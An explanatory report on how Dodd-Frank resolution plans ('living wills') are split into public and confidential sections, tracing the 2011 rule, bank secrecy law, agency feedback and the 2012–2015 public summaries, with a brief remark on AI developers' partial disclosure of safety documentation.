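# Public and confidential sections of bank resolution plans under the Dodd-Frank Act

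## Resolution plans and the secrecy of bank supervision

In a resolution plan, or living will, a large bank explains how its business could be wound down in an orderly way if the bank failed. The largest banks in the United States have filed these plans since 2012 under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the holding companies that own banks, reviews the plans jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of insured banks when they fail. In their joint rules, they call themselves "the agencies".

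Each plan has a short public section, which the agencies post online, and a far longer confidential section that only regulators see. Since 2016 the agencies have also published their letters to named banks about weaknesses in the plans. This is unusual, because bank supervisors generally share their opinion of a bank only with that bank. AI developers similarly publish part of their safety documentation and withhold the rest, so the banks' experience is a possible precedent for them.

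### Lehman Brothers and the purpose of the plans

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 without having prepared for it. According to *Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the unplanned filing reportedly contributed to a disorderly resolution and intensified the financial crisis. No one can know for certain how much a plan would have helped. Officials had to choose between letting a giant firm collapse in disorder and paying to keep it standing. Fearing more failures like Lehman's, the government put tens of billions of dollars of capital and other support into a few large, troubled firms.

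Section 165(d) was an attempt to avoid that choice by making firms plan for their own failure in advance. "Resolution" here means reorganization or liquidation. A company has to show how it could go through bankruptcy without serious damage to the financial system. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required* (2011), the rule that put the section into practice, bars plans from relying on government funding or capital beyond what the company would get in the ordinary course of business.

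The agencies also wanted the plans for their own use. Some large holding companies have thousands of subsidiaries, and a company must match its main business lines and its "critical operations" (those whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability) to the legal entities that carry them out. The FDIC can use this information when it prepares to take over a failing firm, and the Federal Reserve can use it in everyday supervision. A plan can therefore be useful even if nobody follows it, and nobody is obliged to. It does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver, and no one can sue based on it. GAO noted in 2016 that no company had yet used its plan in bankruptcy, so it was uncertain whether the largest companies' plans would work.

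In the United States, a bank writes its own resolution plan and the agencies judge it. International standards issued in 2011 by the Financial Stability Board, a coordinating body of the G20 countries, instead expect public authorities to write the plans. The American system therefore creates two separate things to publish or keep secret, the bank's account of itself and the agencies' opinion of that account.

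### Bankruptcy for the holding company, receivership for the bank

In a large American banking group, a holding company owns one or more insured banks and often a securities dealer, an asset manager and several foreign subsidiaries. If the group fails, these companies do not all go through the same procedure.

The holding company can file under the Bankruptcy Code like any other business. In a Chapter 11 case, the usual form of reorganization, the debtor typically stays in control and keeps some or all of its operations running under court supervision while creditors press their claims. These cases can last for years.

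An insured bank cannot do this. The FDIC takes it over as receiver, under a different law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and itself sells or otherwise disposes of what the bank owns. The clock is different too. The FDIC's planning rule for insured banks, as GAO describes it, calls for a plan that gives depositors access to their insured money within one business day of the failure, while getting the most from the bank's assets and holding down creditors' losses. (Other parts of the group have procedures of their own. A securities dealer can liquidate but cannot reorganize under Chapter 11, and an insurance company falls to state officials.)

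There are two kinds of plan because a parent company and its bank fail under different insolvency laws. The 165(d) plan covers the whole group and assumes that the parent goes through ordinary bankruptcy. The IDI plan, named for the "insured depository institution" inside the group, covers the bank and assumes an FDIC receivership. Only the FDIC requires the IDI plan, under a rule it finalized in January 2012. The agencies meant the two plans to fit together. A 165(d) plan can leave out a subsidiary that falls under another insolvency law only if the subsidiary has less than $50 billion in assets and carries out no critical operation, so a big bank appears in both plans.

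The size thresholds for IDI plans have changed. Under the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024), banks with at least $100 billion in assets file full plans, and banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion make a more limited informational filing. The FDIC has since proposed to exempt the smaller group, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*.

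The orderly liquidation authority in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act is an emergency backup to both plans, though a 165(d) plan must work without it. The authority lets the FDIC act as receiver for a whole financial company, outside bankruptcy, if the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, finds that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private solution is available. For most companies, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must first recommend the receivership by two-thirds votes.

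### From filing to forced divestiture

Section 165(d) first applied to bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The current joint rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans*, requires plans from domestic and foreign banking groups above that size, the eight global systemically important banks (GSIBs) based in the United States, and any nonbank financial company that a council of regulators has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. The agencies can also require plans from some smaller groups. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest and most complex banks file every two years and the rest file every three, some in abbreviated form.

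Both agencies then review the plan. Under section 165(d), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, they decide whether it "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" under the Bankruptcy Code. "Not credible" is the usual shorthand for the whole phrase. The rule defines a rapid and orderly resolution as one that a company can complete within a reasonable period and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to American financial stability, but there is no matching definition of "credible". GAO asked eight of the larger filers, and nearly all of them called credibility a subjective standard that the regulators had not clearly defined. Officials answered that banks and their strategies differ, so a weakness that is minor at one bank may be grave at another. That is a reasonable point,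 but in 2016 the FDIC was also treating its framework for assessing plans as confidential, so banks had to revise their plans without seeing the framework used to assess them.

Both agencies must agree to find a plan "not credible." When the FDIC's board reached that conclusion about the 2013 plans of the largest filers, the Federal Reserve's board did not join it, so the statutory consequences never began. The absence of a finding did not mean that a plan had passed, because neither the statute nor the 2011 rule required the agencies to reach a verdict each time they reviewed a plan. The current rule requires them to send every filer a feedback letter, normally within twelve months, that either identifies the weaknesses they found or confirms that they found none.

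In the letter, the agencies sort weaknesses into two grades. A *deficiency* is a weakness that both agencies agree could undermine the plan's feasibility, alone or together with other aspects of the plan. Deficiencies make a plan not credible. A *shortcoming* is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility but "does not rise to the level of a deficiency for both" agencies. So if one agency thinks a flaw is fatal and the other does not, the letter can list it as a shortcoming, and a reader may have no way to tell it from a flaw that both agencies thought minor. If a bank leaves a shortcoming unaddressed, the agencies may upgrade it to a deficiency in the next round, though they can also find a deficiency where they had earlier noted nothing.

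A bank whose plan has a deficiency must submit a revised plan by a deadline that the statute leaves to the agencies. Their rule sets it at 90 days unless they jointly choose a shorter or longer period. With the revised plan, the bank must explain how it has dealt with each deficiency, what changes it proposes to its business or corporate structure, and why the plan is now credible.

If the bank misses the deadline, or if both agencies decide that the revision does not cure the deficiencies, the agencies may impose stricter requirements for capital, leverage or liquidity, or restrict the growth, activities or operations of the company or any subsidiary. These measures last until the bank submits an adequate plan. If two years pass without one, the agencies may order the company to sell certain assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council and find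 that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

The agencies don't have to impose any of these sanctions, and the process is slow. If they take their full year to review a plan and the bank takes its full 90 days to revise it, they can't force a sale until more than three years after the bank filed the faulty plan. By then, a bank on the two-year cycle would have had another plan due. For most of that time, pressure on the bank has to come from elsewhere, possibly from a published letter.

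### Confidential supervisory information

Ordinarily there would be no published letter. What examiners learn and conclude about a bank is *confidential supervisory information*, a term that, as the law firm Simpson Thacher explains in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), generally refers to the supervisory and examination records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects. (The privilege lets regulators resist handing such material over in court.)

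Banks must keep supervisory information secret, as regulators must. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Under its existing rules, summarized in OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bank needs the OCC's prior approval to disclose nonpublic supervisory material, with some exceptions, so it cannot advertise a favorable examination report. The rules also indicate that anyone who leaks such material could face criminal penalties. In the early years of resolution planning, the agencies' feedback had the same status as examination findings. GAO found that companies could not disclose it or even discuss it with one another.

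Supervisors give several reasons for this secrecy, which the OCC (2026) set out in August while proposing to loosen its own rules. Supervision depends on candid exchange, and a bank will not speak openly to an examiner if it expects the conversation to become public. Bad news can also drive away customers and investors. At worst, it can set off a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money before others do and cause the failure they fear. An examiner who knows that criticism might cause a run will also be slower to criticize.

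The argument that disclosure could cause runs is weaker for resolution plans than for examinations. An examination may uncover bad loans that make a bank more likely to fail. A deficiency in a resolution plan concerns what would happen after a failure, and even a healthy bank can have one. Still, a creditor who learns that a bank's bankruptcy would be messy has some reason to withdraw money early.

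Banks also have a competitive reason to want secrecy. When the agencies asked for comments on their draft rule in 2011, commenters often raised confidentiality, arguing that the plans would contain sensitive business information and that disclosure would significantly harm the firms that filed them. Under the current rule, a full plan identifies the company's major counterparties, describes its hedging strategies and lists potential obstacles to winding it down.

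The OCC wrote that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and hinder government accountability by limiting public access to information about how it supervises banks. Its proposal would expand that access only modestly. Like the FDIC's plan in *Disclosure of Information* (2026), it would mainly let banks share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. The OCC's proposal would also provide for the release of some older material.

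The other legal support for secrecy comes from two of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that a person gives the government. Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that a regulator of financial institutions prepares or uses. Roughly, exemption 4 protects the bank's secrets and exemption 8 protects the supervisor's, although a single document can fall under both. The joint rule on resolution plans lets a bank request confidential treatment under exemption 4 and otherwise refers to whatever FOIA exemptions apply.

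An exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not by itself require it to. Congress has required the publication of some supervisory results for named banks, including final enforcement orders, evaluations of how well banks serve their local communities, and summaries of the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. The resolution plan letters are unusual because they contain working criticism that an examiner would normally send only to a bank's management, and because no provision of section 165(d) requires their publication. The agencies nonetheless published such letters in April 2016, when they jointly found five banks' plans not credible, and they still do. In September 2026 they released feedback letters for 15 banking organizations on plans received the previous October.

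## The 2011 rule that divided each plan into two parts

Section 165(d) requires a company to report its plan to the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, but does not require anyone to publish any part of it. The omission was probably deliberate, because Congress addressed publication elsewhere in the same section of the U.S. Code. There it required the publication of stress test summaries and allowed, but did not require, the Federal Reserve to make large companies disclose information that would help markets judge their risks.

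Another provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, Section 112, requires the Federal Reserve and FDIC to keep confidential any data, information and reports that companies submit under Title I of the Act, including resolution plans. The agencies cited this provision in the preamble to their 2011 rule.

The public section was the agencies' own addition. It was not in the draft rule they released for comment in April 2011. In *Final “Living Wills” Requirements for Large Financial Institutions*, the bank lawyer Bradley Sabel described the public section and clearer guidance on how the agencies would protect sensitive material as changes from the proposal. The FDIC also divided plans into public and confidential sections in its separate rule for IDI plans.

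### The banks' request and the agencies' answer

The agencies received 22 comment letters on the draft, and most commenters wanted them to treat the plans as exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). SIFMA (2011), a trade group for securities firms, banks and asset managers, wrote jointly with five other financial associations. They compared resolution planning to a bank examination and asked for the same protection. They proposed that the final rule acknowledge that banks had created the plans for the "use of" supervisors (wording that follows FOIA's exemption for supervisory records) and make the plans the supervisors' property. They also wanted safeguards such as lists of the people allowed to see a plan and an electronic record of who had opened it.

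The associations opposed publishing even a summary. They argued that a partial account could mislead the market or make a crisis worse. They also said that competitors not covered by the rule could exploit the information, and that foreign supervisors were unlikely to impose the same duty on their own banks. Details of how companies within a group fund one another, for example, would be useless to most customers but valuable to a rival. The associations added that securities law already governed what a company had to tell investors about its plan.

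The agencies were responding in part to a proposal from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit. Charles Taylor (2011), who directed Pew's Financial Reform Project, sent them standards that called for regular publication of a "comprehensive summary" of every plan. The summary would describe business lines and legal entities in enough detail for creditors to understand broadly who would handle their claims and how. The chairman, the chief executive, the external auditor and the examiners in charge from both agencies would publicly attest that the summary described the plan fairly. If the plan was unsatisfactory, they would withhold the attestation, and the public would instead see a summary of how the bank meant to fix the plan.

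The agencies' final position was much closer to that of the banks. They agreed that the plans would contain detailed internal information that companies do not normally publish and that supervisors normally see in their work. They wrote that releasing it would reduce the quality and extent of what banks supplied, and could hamper the agencies' efforts to encourage an orderly unwinding in a crisis. They said they "certainly expect" large portions of the plans to qualify for the FOIA exemptions for commercial secrets and supervisory records.

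Some of the details the rule required were already public or not sensitive, and the agencies wrote that these "should be made public". They therefore divided each plan to separate these details from the confidential material, rather than declaring whole plans exempt from disclosure.

The agencies' reason for having a public section was modest. They expected each plan to contain both harmless and sensitive material, and they required the banks to separate the two. They did not argue that creditors should be able to judge whether a bank could fail safely, or that publicity would push banks to write better plans. The separation may also be how the agencies reconciled publication with their duty of confidentiality under section 112, though they did not say so. The Clearing House (2011), an association of large commercial banks that had signed the joint letter, listed "greater confidentiality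 protections" among the changes it had advocated and obtained. It had opposed publishing any summary, but apparently still considered the outcome on confidentiality a gain.

### What each part must contain

The public section is an executive summary that describes the company's business and includes eleven items, each required only "to the extent material to an understanding of the covered company". The rule does not separately list the contents of the confidential section, which is the rest of what a plan must contain. The first eleven rows of this table show each public item next to the main additional information that the 2011 rule required on that subject in a full plan. The last three rows cover subjects that a bank can leave out of the public section.

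| Subject | Public section | Confidential section |
|---|---|---|
| Material entities | Names | Ownership, location, licensing and key managers of each |
| Core business lines | Description | The entities that carry out each line, and how the company determines its market value |
| Finances | Assets, liabilities, capital and major funding sources, for the group or by segment | The parent's own balance sheet, figures for each material entity, and each one's funding, liquidity and capital needs in normal times and in distress |
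| Derivatives and hedging | Description of activities | Booking practices, material hedges, hedging strategies and the process for setting exposure limits |
| Payment, clearing and settlement systems | List of material memberships | The entities, operations and business lines tied to each membership |
| Foreign operations | Description | The risks they pose to the company's American operations, and its strategy for those risks |
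| Supervisory authorities | Identities of the material ones | Contact details, and the foreign authorities responsible for resolving foreign entities |
| Principal officers | Identities | The executive in charge of the plan, and contacts at the material entities |
| Governance of resolution planning | Description of structure and processes | Internal policies and controls, and the results of any practice exercise |
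| Management information systems | Description of the material ones | Inventory with owners, licenses and uses, and gaps in the company's ability to produce data promptly |
| Resolution strategy | High-level description, covering such items as the range of potential purchasers | Key assumptions, specific actions and the time that each step would take |
| Major counterparties | No item | Names, and whether the failure of each would endanger the company |
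| Links within the group | No item | Shared staff and systems, guarantees, credit exposures and default clauses |
| Weaknesses | No item | Potential obstacles to carrying out the plan, with remedies and a timeline |

Nine of the eleven public items describe the company as a going concern, and only the items on governance and strategy deal with its failure. The materiality qualifier also focuses on the operating company, since the test is whether a fact helps the reader understand the company, not the plan. For example, a bank might depend on a software license that the vendor could cancel in a bankruptcy. That dependence might be enough to make the plan fail, but it would tell an outsider almost nothing about the bank's business.

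The full plan also has a separate executive summary, written for regulators. In it, the bank must describe the key elements of its strategy, the material changes since its last plan, and anything it has done to fix weaknesses or make the plan more effective. Only the strategy has a counterpart among the public items, so someone who reads a bank's public summaries every year may never learn what the bank changed or why.

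The agencies did not expect much new information in the public sections. They wrote that the text had to be detailed enough for the public to understand the business but could be "high level in nature and based on publicly available information". Sabel expected only the description of the strategy to be new. The confidential part is much larger. The agencies estimated that a company filing a full plan for the first time would spend an average of 9,200 hours on it, and some plans came to tens of thousands of pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*.

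The agencies rewrote the rule in 2019 but kept the division, which now appears in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, at section 243.11 for the Federal Reserve and section 381.11 for the FDIC. The same eleven items apply to full plans and to "targeted" plans. In a targeted plan, a bank updates the core elements (capital, liquidity and any plan to recapitalize), reports changes and answers specific questions from the agencies. The "reduced" plans that some companies may file require only four items: the names of material entities, the core business lines, the principal officers, and a high-level description of the strategy that refers to the applicable insolvency regimes.

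A reduced plan consists mainly of changes since the last one, but the public section does not have to mention them. The 2019 rule introduced a waiver that a company with no identified critical operations can request from the requirement to have a process for finding them. The company must state publicly that it wants the waiver, but must put its reasons in the confidential section.

### Confidential treatment and the bar on lawsuits

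A bank chooses what to put in the confidential section when it writes the plan, but that choice does not settle the material's legal status. The agencies promise to treat the section as confidential only "to the extent permitted by law". A bank that requests protection for its commercial secrets should give supporting reasons. The agencies decide which exemptions apply, and whether they can release any parts separately, only if somebody requests the plan under FOIA.

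Sabel thought this left banks exposed. He wrote that the exemption for supervisory records would have protected them more clearly, but the agencies had in effect limited it to examination reports. FOIA exemptions also do not apply to congressional subpoenas, and the first plans were due in the summer of a presidential election year. He also warned that a bank cannot claim confidentiality for something it has already made public, so a carelessly drafted public section might lead an agency or a court to conclude that the bank had given up confidentiality for the underlying details.

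That warning gives a bank a legal reason to keep its summary vague. Each specific sentence about the strategy could weaken the bank's claim to keep related details confidential, while a sentence copied from its annual report carries no such risk.

Liability is a weaker consideration on the other side, because section 165(d) itself bars lawsuits over a plan, and the public section is part of the plan. The agencies' rule adds that the rule creates no right to sue over anything the agencies do about a plan. Suppose an investor buys a bank's bonds after reading in its public summary that several buyers could take over its main businesses. If the bank fails, no buyer appears, and the investor loses money, the investor cannot sue on the plan or hold anyone to the strategy.

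The bar on private lawsuits based on a plan does not extend to the same claim in a securities filing, which securities law governs. The industry associations also treated disclosure to investors as a separate matter. The agencies still review plans for compliance with the whole rule, and the Federal Reserve, in consultation with the FDIC, can take action over a violation. A bank that left out a required item would therefore risk action by its regulators, even though readers could not sue over the plan.

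The bar on lawsuits protects a bank whether its summary is frank or uninformative, but only a frank summary puts its secrets at risk. So although the bar could plausibly make banks more forthcoming, by letting them describe a hypothetical failure without fear of being sued if events turn out differently, they still have a reason to say little.

### The bank as author of its own summary

The bank writes the public section, and no one has to certify that it is accurate. The bank's board of directors must approve the plan before submission, but the agencies said expressly that directors do not have to attest to it. The rule also does not require an auditor or examiner to compare the public section with the confidential plan and confirm that it is a fair account, a check that Pew had wanted.

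There are decent reasons to have the bank write the public summary. It knows its own structure best, and it can reuse text that its lawyers have already cleared for securities filings. If the agencies wrote or certified the summary, readers would probably take it as an official opinion of the plan. Pew's proposal would have made that opinion explicit, since the public could have inferred from a missing examiner's signature that something was wrong. In 2011 the agencies had not yet reviewed any plans under the rule, and they did not expect to find the first ones deficient. Public certification at that stage would have forced them to either endorse plans they regarded as a first attempt or alarm creditors about them.

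The strongest reason for secrecy is that the rule requires a company to list the weaknesses that could stop its plan from working. Few companies would do that thoroughly if their creditors were going to read the list, and a plan that listed no weaknesses would be of little use to a regulator.

Critics object that the public section describes a bank but gives readers little basis for judging whether its plan would work. The funding needs, assumptions and obstacles are all in the confidential section, and the bank, which writes the plan, has an obvious interest in appearing safe. *Breathing Life Into Living Wills*, by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that creditors, shareholders and trading partners could not price a bank's risk from so little information, so they could exert no discipline on it. The group suggested that the Federal Reserve use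 its stress tests as a model for how much to disclose. Public Citizen's *Banks Defy American Taxpayers With Empty Wills* complained that the first summaries contained excerpts from shareholder reports, a practice that the agencies' preamble to the rule had in effect invited.

The descriptive items have some value. The Office of Financial Research (2016), a research body within the Treasury and outside the two agencies that ran the process, used what it called the "limited data" in the public filings to conclude that banks did not appear to have made their operations less complex. This finding is evidence about whether the policy was working, but it concerns how the banks were structured rather than the quality of their plans.

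A public section could reveal more or less about strategy, depending on how the bank and its regulators read the phrase "at a high level". After the agencies finalized the rule, an observer quoted in American Banker's *Regulators looking for quality over quantity on living wills* listed the contents of the public disclosure among the "very big uncertainties" that institutions were still negotiating one by one.

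The agencies' reasons justify withholding the details, but they do less to explain why the public list leaves out weaknesses. If a bank can describe its strategy at a high level without revealing secrets, it could presumably describe the main obstacles to that strategy in the same way, or at least report what it had changed since the last plan. The worry about candor applies here to some extent, because a bank that had to publish even a short list of obstacles might trim the confidential list to match. The agencies could have avoided that problem by publishing their own criticisms instead of the bank's, but the 2011 rule did not require them to publish any of their conclusions about a plan.

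## The first public summaries and private feedback, 2012 to early 2016

Eleven banking groups, which the agencies called the "first wave", filed the first resolution plans by July 1, 2012. Seven were American: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and State Street. The other four, Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS, were European banks with large American operations. Four more companies filed in 2013, and another 116, generally much smaller or simpler, followed that December. Anyone could read the public summary of each plan, but until April 2016 the agencies gave their detailed criticism of a plan only to the bank that filed it.

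### The summaries of July 2012

In its first public section, JPMorgan Chase (2012) gave one heading to each of the eleven items in the rule, the last of which, on page 28, was the strategy for resolving the bank if it failed. It took its figures for assets, liabilities, capital and funding from its 2011 annual report and repeatedly referred readers to that report. It also stated that the bank had more than 5,500 branches and over $132 billion in credit card loans.

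JPMorgan's introduction was confident but not very informative. The bank wrote that its plan would work within a reasonable time, without disrupting the financial system or exposing taxpayers to losses. It described two ways this could happen. Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the emergency alternative to bankruptcy, the FDIC could recapitalize the group and keep it open. In bankruptcy, the group's critical operations would continue while its customers and their accounts moved to other providers. JPMorgan put the Title II route first and praised it at length, although a 165(d) plan has to work without Title II.

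Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer, labor and civil rights groups, made the fullest criticism in its 2013 letter to the agencies, *Resolution Plans And Credit Exposure Reports Filed Under Dodd-Frank Section 165(d)*. The coalition welcomed the decision to have public sections and accepted that trade secrets had to stay out of them. But it found virtually nothing in the first eleven sections that was not already in the banks' securities filings, and it argued that they failed even the rule's own test of letting the public understand each bank's business.

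JPMorgan was its main example. A Federal Reserve study had estimated that the bank had 3,391 subsidiaries, 451 of them abroad. The public section listed 25 "material entities" and, by the coalition's count, expressly stated where four of them had been formed. The coalition wanted a chart of the subsidiaries, with who owned what and under which country's or state's law. It also complained that readers could not find out:

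- the assets and liabilities of individual subsidiaries
- which companies in the group had guaranteed one another's debts
- how far the bank had reused collateral for other financial purposes
- how its assets and liabilities were spread across different countries' insolvency systems

A material entity is one that matters to a critical operation or a core business line, so the list should be short, and the gap between 25 and 3,391 is less serious than it looks. The rule had required only the entities' names. The request for a chart is harder to dismiss, because most of the information was already in corporate registries across many jurisdictions and the bank could have compiled it without revealing any secrets. Information about guarantees and the reuse of collateral is closer to the funding details that banks had told the agencies a rival could exploit.

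The coalition also doubted that regulators would fix the plans without outside pressure. It cited William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and an article by Brad Miller, then a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, who called for credible plans "now". In a July 2014 report, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee pointed out that a large financial company is not obliged to file for bankruptcy and could have an incentive to wait until the FDIC had to step in under Title II.

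Nearly all of the nine academics and credit rating agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2016 report called the public sections from 2012 through 2014 uninformative. GAO also cited a 2013 article by Jacopo Carmassi and Richard Herring, who studied the eleven summaries from 2012 and concluded that they did not help markets discipline the banks. In some cases, the summaries did not even improve public understanding of the banks' business.

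Investors mostly ignored the public summaries. Most of the companies GAO interviewed had received few or no comments on their plans from shareholders or creditors. GAO also read transcripts of investor conferences that five of the larger filers held between August 2014 and June 2015. The companies generally did not discuss resolution plans in their presentations, and only three securities analysts asked about them. Investors may have seen nothing new in the summaries, or they may not have cared much how a bank would fail while failure seemed remote. In the second case, better summaries would not have helped.

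### The split of August 2014

The agencies answered the 2012 plans with common instructions instead of individual criticism. In guidance that they published in April 2013, they told the eleven banks to justify their assumptions and to deal with five obstacles:

- several insolvency proceedings competing with one another
- foreign authorities that might not cooperate
- services that might stop when a connected company failed
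- counterparties whose reactions could disrupt operations
- too little cash to keep critical operations going

The agencies also moved the next deadline from July to October 2013. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) noted an "odd contrast" in that some companies in the later waves got more guidance, through specific questions and follow-up meetings, than most of the first eleven.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC announced their conclusions on the 2013 plans on August 5, 2014, in *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014). They credited the banks with improving their narratives and trying to address the five obstacles, but found two failings common to the plans. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, counterparties, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. They had also failed to make,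 or even to identify, the kinds of changes to their structure and practices that an orderly failure would require.

The agencies told the banks to show progress on five things in their 2015 plans. They wanted simpler legal structures, and holding companies organized to make resolution easier. They wanted financial contracts that would temporarily prevent counterparties from terminating them when a bank became insolvent. (Lehman's bankruptcy had led to the termination of more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.) They also wanted shared services, such as information technology, to keep running through a failure, and banks to be able to produce reliable information quickly.

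The two agencies agreed on all of this and on the text of a letter to each bank, but disagreed about its legal effect. The FDIC's board determined under section 165(d) that the eleven plans were not credible and would not facilitate an orderly resolution. The Federal Reserve's board determined only that the banks had to take action to improve. FDIC director Jeremiah Norton explained in *Statement of Jeremiah O. Norton* (2014) that the FDIC's vote alone could not produce a notice of deficiencies, so no deadline for revised plans started to run.

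In a separate statement, the Federal Reserve (2014) defended its choice on grounds of fair notice. The agencies had written in 2011 that they did not expect to find the initial plans deficient and that those plans would be a foundation for better ones over the next few years. The agencies had also not given the banks joint comments on their 2013 plans before the banks filed their 2014 plans, so a formal finding in August 2014 would have required the banks to revise plans they had already replaced. The Federal Reserve wrote that it expected to find a bank's 2015 plan deficient if the bank did not satisfactorily address the problems in its letter.

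In *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers* (2014), FDIC Vice Chairman Thomas Hoenig rejected the claim that the banks had lacked guidance. He argued that bankruptcy law was itself a guide and that many of the banks employed teams of experts who prepared restructuring plans for clients around the world. He judged every plan deficient, writing that despite their thousands of pages, the plans offered no credible path through bankruptcy that did not depend on unrealistic assumptions and direct or indirect public support.

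Hoenig supported this with facts about the banks' size and funding:

- The eight largest American banking firms had assets equal to 65 percent of the country's GDP.
- The three largest held derivatives with an average face value of more than $60 trillion each, 30 percent more than at the start of the crisis.
- By his measure the largest firms had nearly 22 dollars of assets for each dollar of capital, compared with about 12 in the rest of the industry.
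- None had shown where it would borrow from private lenders to keep operating in bankruptcy.

He also thought it foolish to assume that foreign governments would let money leave their countries during a crisis.

Hoenig made a strong case that these banks would be hard to put through bankruptcy. His case against any particular plan was weaker, because he did not discuss any bank's plan individually and, apart from the point about borrowing, relied mostly on aggregate figures. He ended by asking for a "greater part of these plans" to be disclosed so that market participants could judge whether the banks were making progress.

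The two boards disagreed partly about how patient to be with the banks and partly about the statute's purpose. Hoenig treated the words "not credible" as a standard that a plan either met or failed, while the Federal Reserve treated them as a sanction to withhold while banks learned to write better plans. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg seems to have seen value in both approaches. In *Issuance of Joint Letters to the First-Wave Resolution Plan Filers* (2014), he called the letters the most important step so far because they directed banks to make specific changes.

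The two agencies split the same way in March 2015 over the 2014 plans of three foreign banks in the second wave. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve's board did not join that finding. According to American Banker's *Regulators rebuke living wills of three more banks*, one of the weaknesses was inadequate analysis of the connections within the firms.

### The contents of the private letters

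The August 2014 announcement named the eleven banks and described two common failings, five required improvements and the FDIC's finding. It did not identify which bank had which problem. The agencies wrote that the shortcomings varied across the firms and that the details were in the individual letters, which they did not publish.

The public finding was therefore harsh but almost useless for comparing banks. It applied equally to State Street, which mainly looks after securities for other investors, and to Goldman Sachs, a trading and investment bank, so it did not help creditors judge which would be safer to lend to. Outsiders also could not check in 2015 whether a particular bank had fixed what the agencies had told it to fix.

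The agencies and the banks continued to talk privately after the letters. According to GAO, which reviewed the notes, the agencies met each first-wave bank in September 2014, and the banks kept asking for clarification of the assumptions they had to use. In December the agencies offered to look at parts of the 2015 plans in advance. They sent written comments in February 2015, telling banks, for example, where they had made an assumption the agencies did not allow. Agency staff warned the banks that these comments did not bind either board.

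Most of the ten larger companies that GAO interviewed complained that the guidance and feedback lacked specifics and seemed to be written for the whole industry. One company could not tell what the agencies meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure", a phrase that also appeared in the public announcement. Several said that communication had improved more recently. If the companies were right about the early feedback, the agencies could probably have published much of it without exposing company secrets. But GAO found company-specific criticism in the February 2015 comments, and the usual reasons for confidentiality apply more clearly to such criticism.

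Secrecy also kept the banks from comparing their feedback, so each had to work alone on problems that several of them shared. A bankruptcy lawyer told GAO that everyone would benefit if the regulators were more open about their standards and let companies work together on common obstacles. Two academics argued that the public was being asked to place too much trust in regulators who had failed in 2008, without seeing how they worked.

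### The fuller summaries of 2015

In August 2014 the agencies had also promised to explore ways of making future plans more transparent. They followed this up in February 2015 with written instructions for the twelve large companies due to file that July, the original eleven and one more American bank. Each public section now had to include:

- more detail on each material entity, such as its type of business, its links to other parts of the group and "a general indication of capital and funding sources"
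- the strategy for resolving each material entity in a way that limited risk to the financial system
- a high-level description of what the company would look like afterwards
- the steps the company was taking to make itself easier to resolve in bankruptcy

All four requirements concern failure more than everyday business, so they partly filled the gap the 2011 rule had left. The last one mattered most for accountability, because the rule did not require a bank to tell the public what it had changed. The agencies still did not ask banks to publish the remaining obstacles.

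The consulting firm PwC (2015) found that the new summaries gave more insight into the banks' strategies than any before them. Six of the eight American banks chose a strategy called *single point of entry*, in which only the parent company goes bankrupt. Its shareholders and long-term unsecured creditors bear the losses, while a new company takes over the subsidiaries and keeps them open. The other two banks planned to use a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC sets up to keep a failed bank's business going. Single point of entry had never been tried in a bankruptcy court, and some academics told GAO that it might not work if the trouble started in a foreign subsidiary.

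GAO went back to the stakeholders who had criticized the earlier summaries, and most thought the 2015 versions were better. They liked the added information on how the groups were organized and how companies within them funded one another. They still wanted a consolidated balance sheet and a consistent format that would let them compare banks.

GAO used the new summaries to count reforms. At least nine of the eleven first-wave banks reported steps such as closing legal entities, leaving lines of business or grouping similar subsidiaries. At least eight had signed an industry agreement to suspend counterparties' termination rights. At least ten had taken steps to keep shared services running, for example by moving staff and equipment into separate service companies. These were the banks' own accounts, but unlike the 2012 summaries, they let outsiders compare the reported steps with what the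 agencies had publicly demanded in August 2014.

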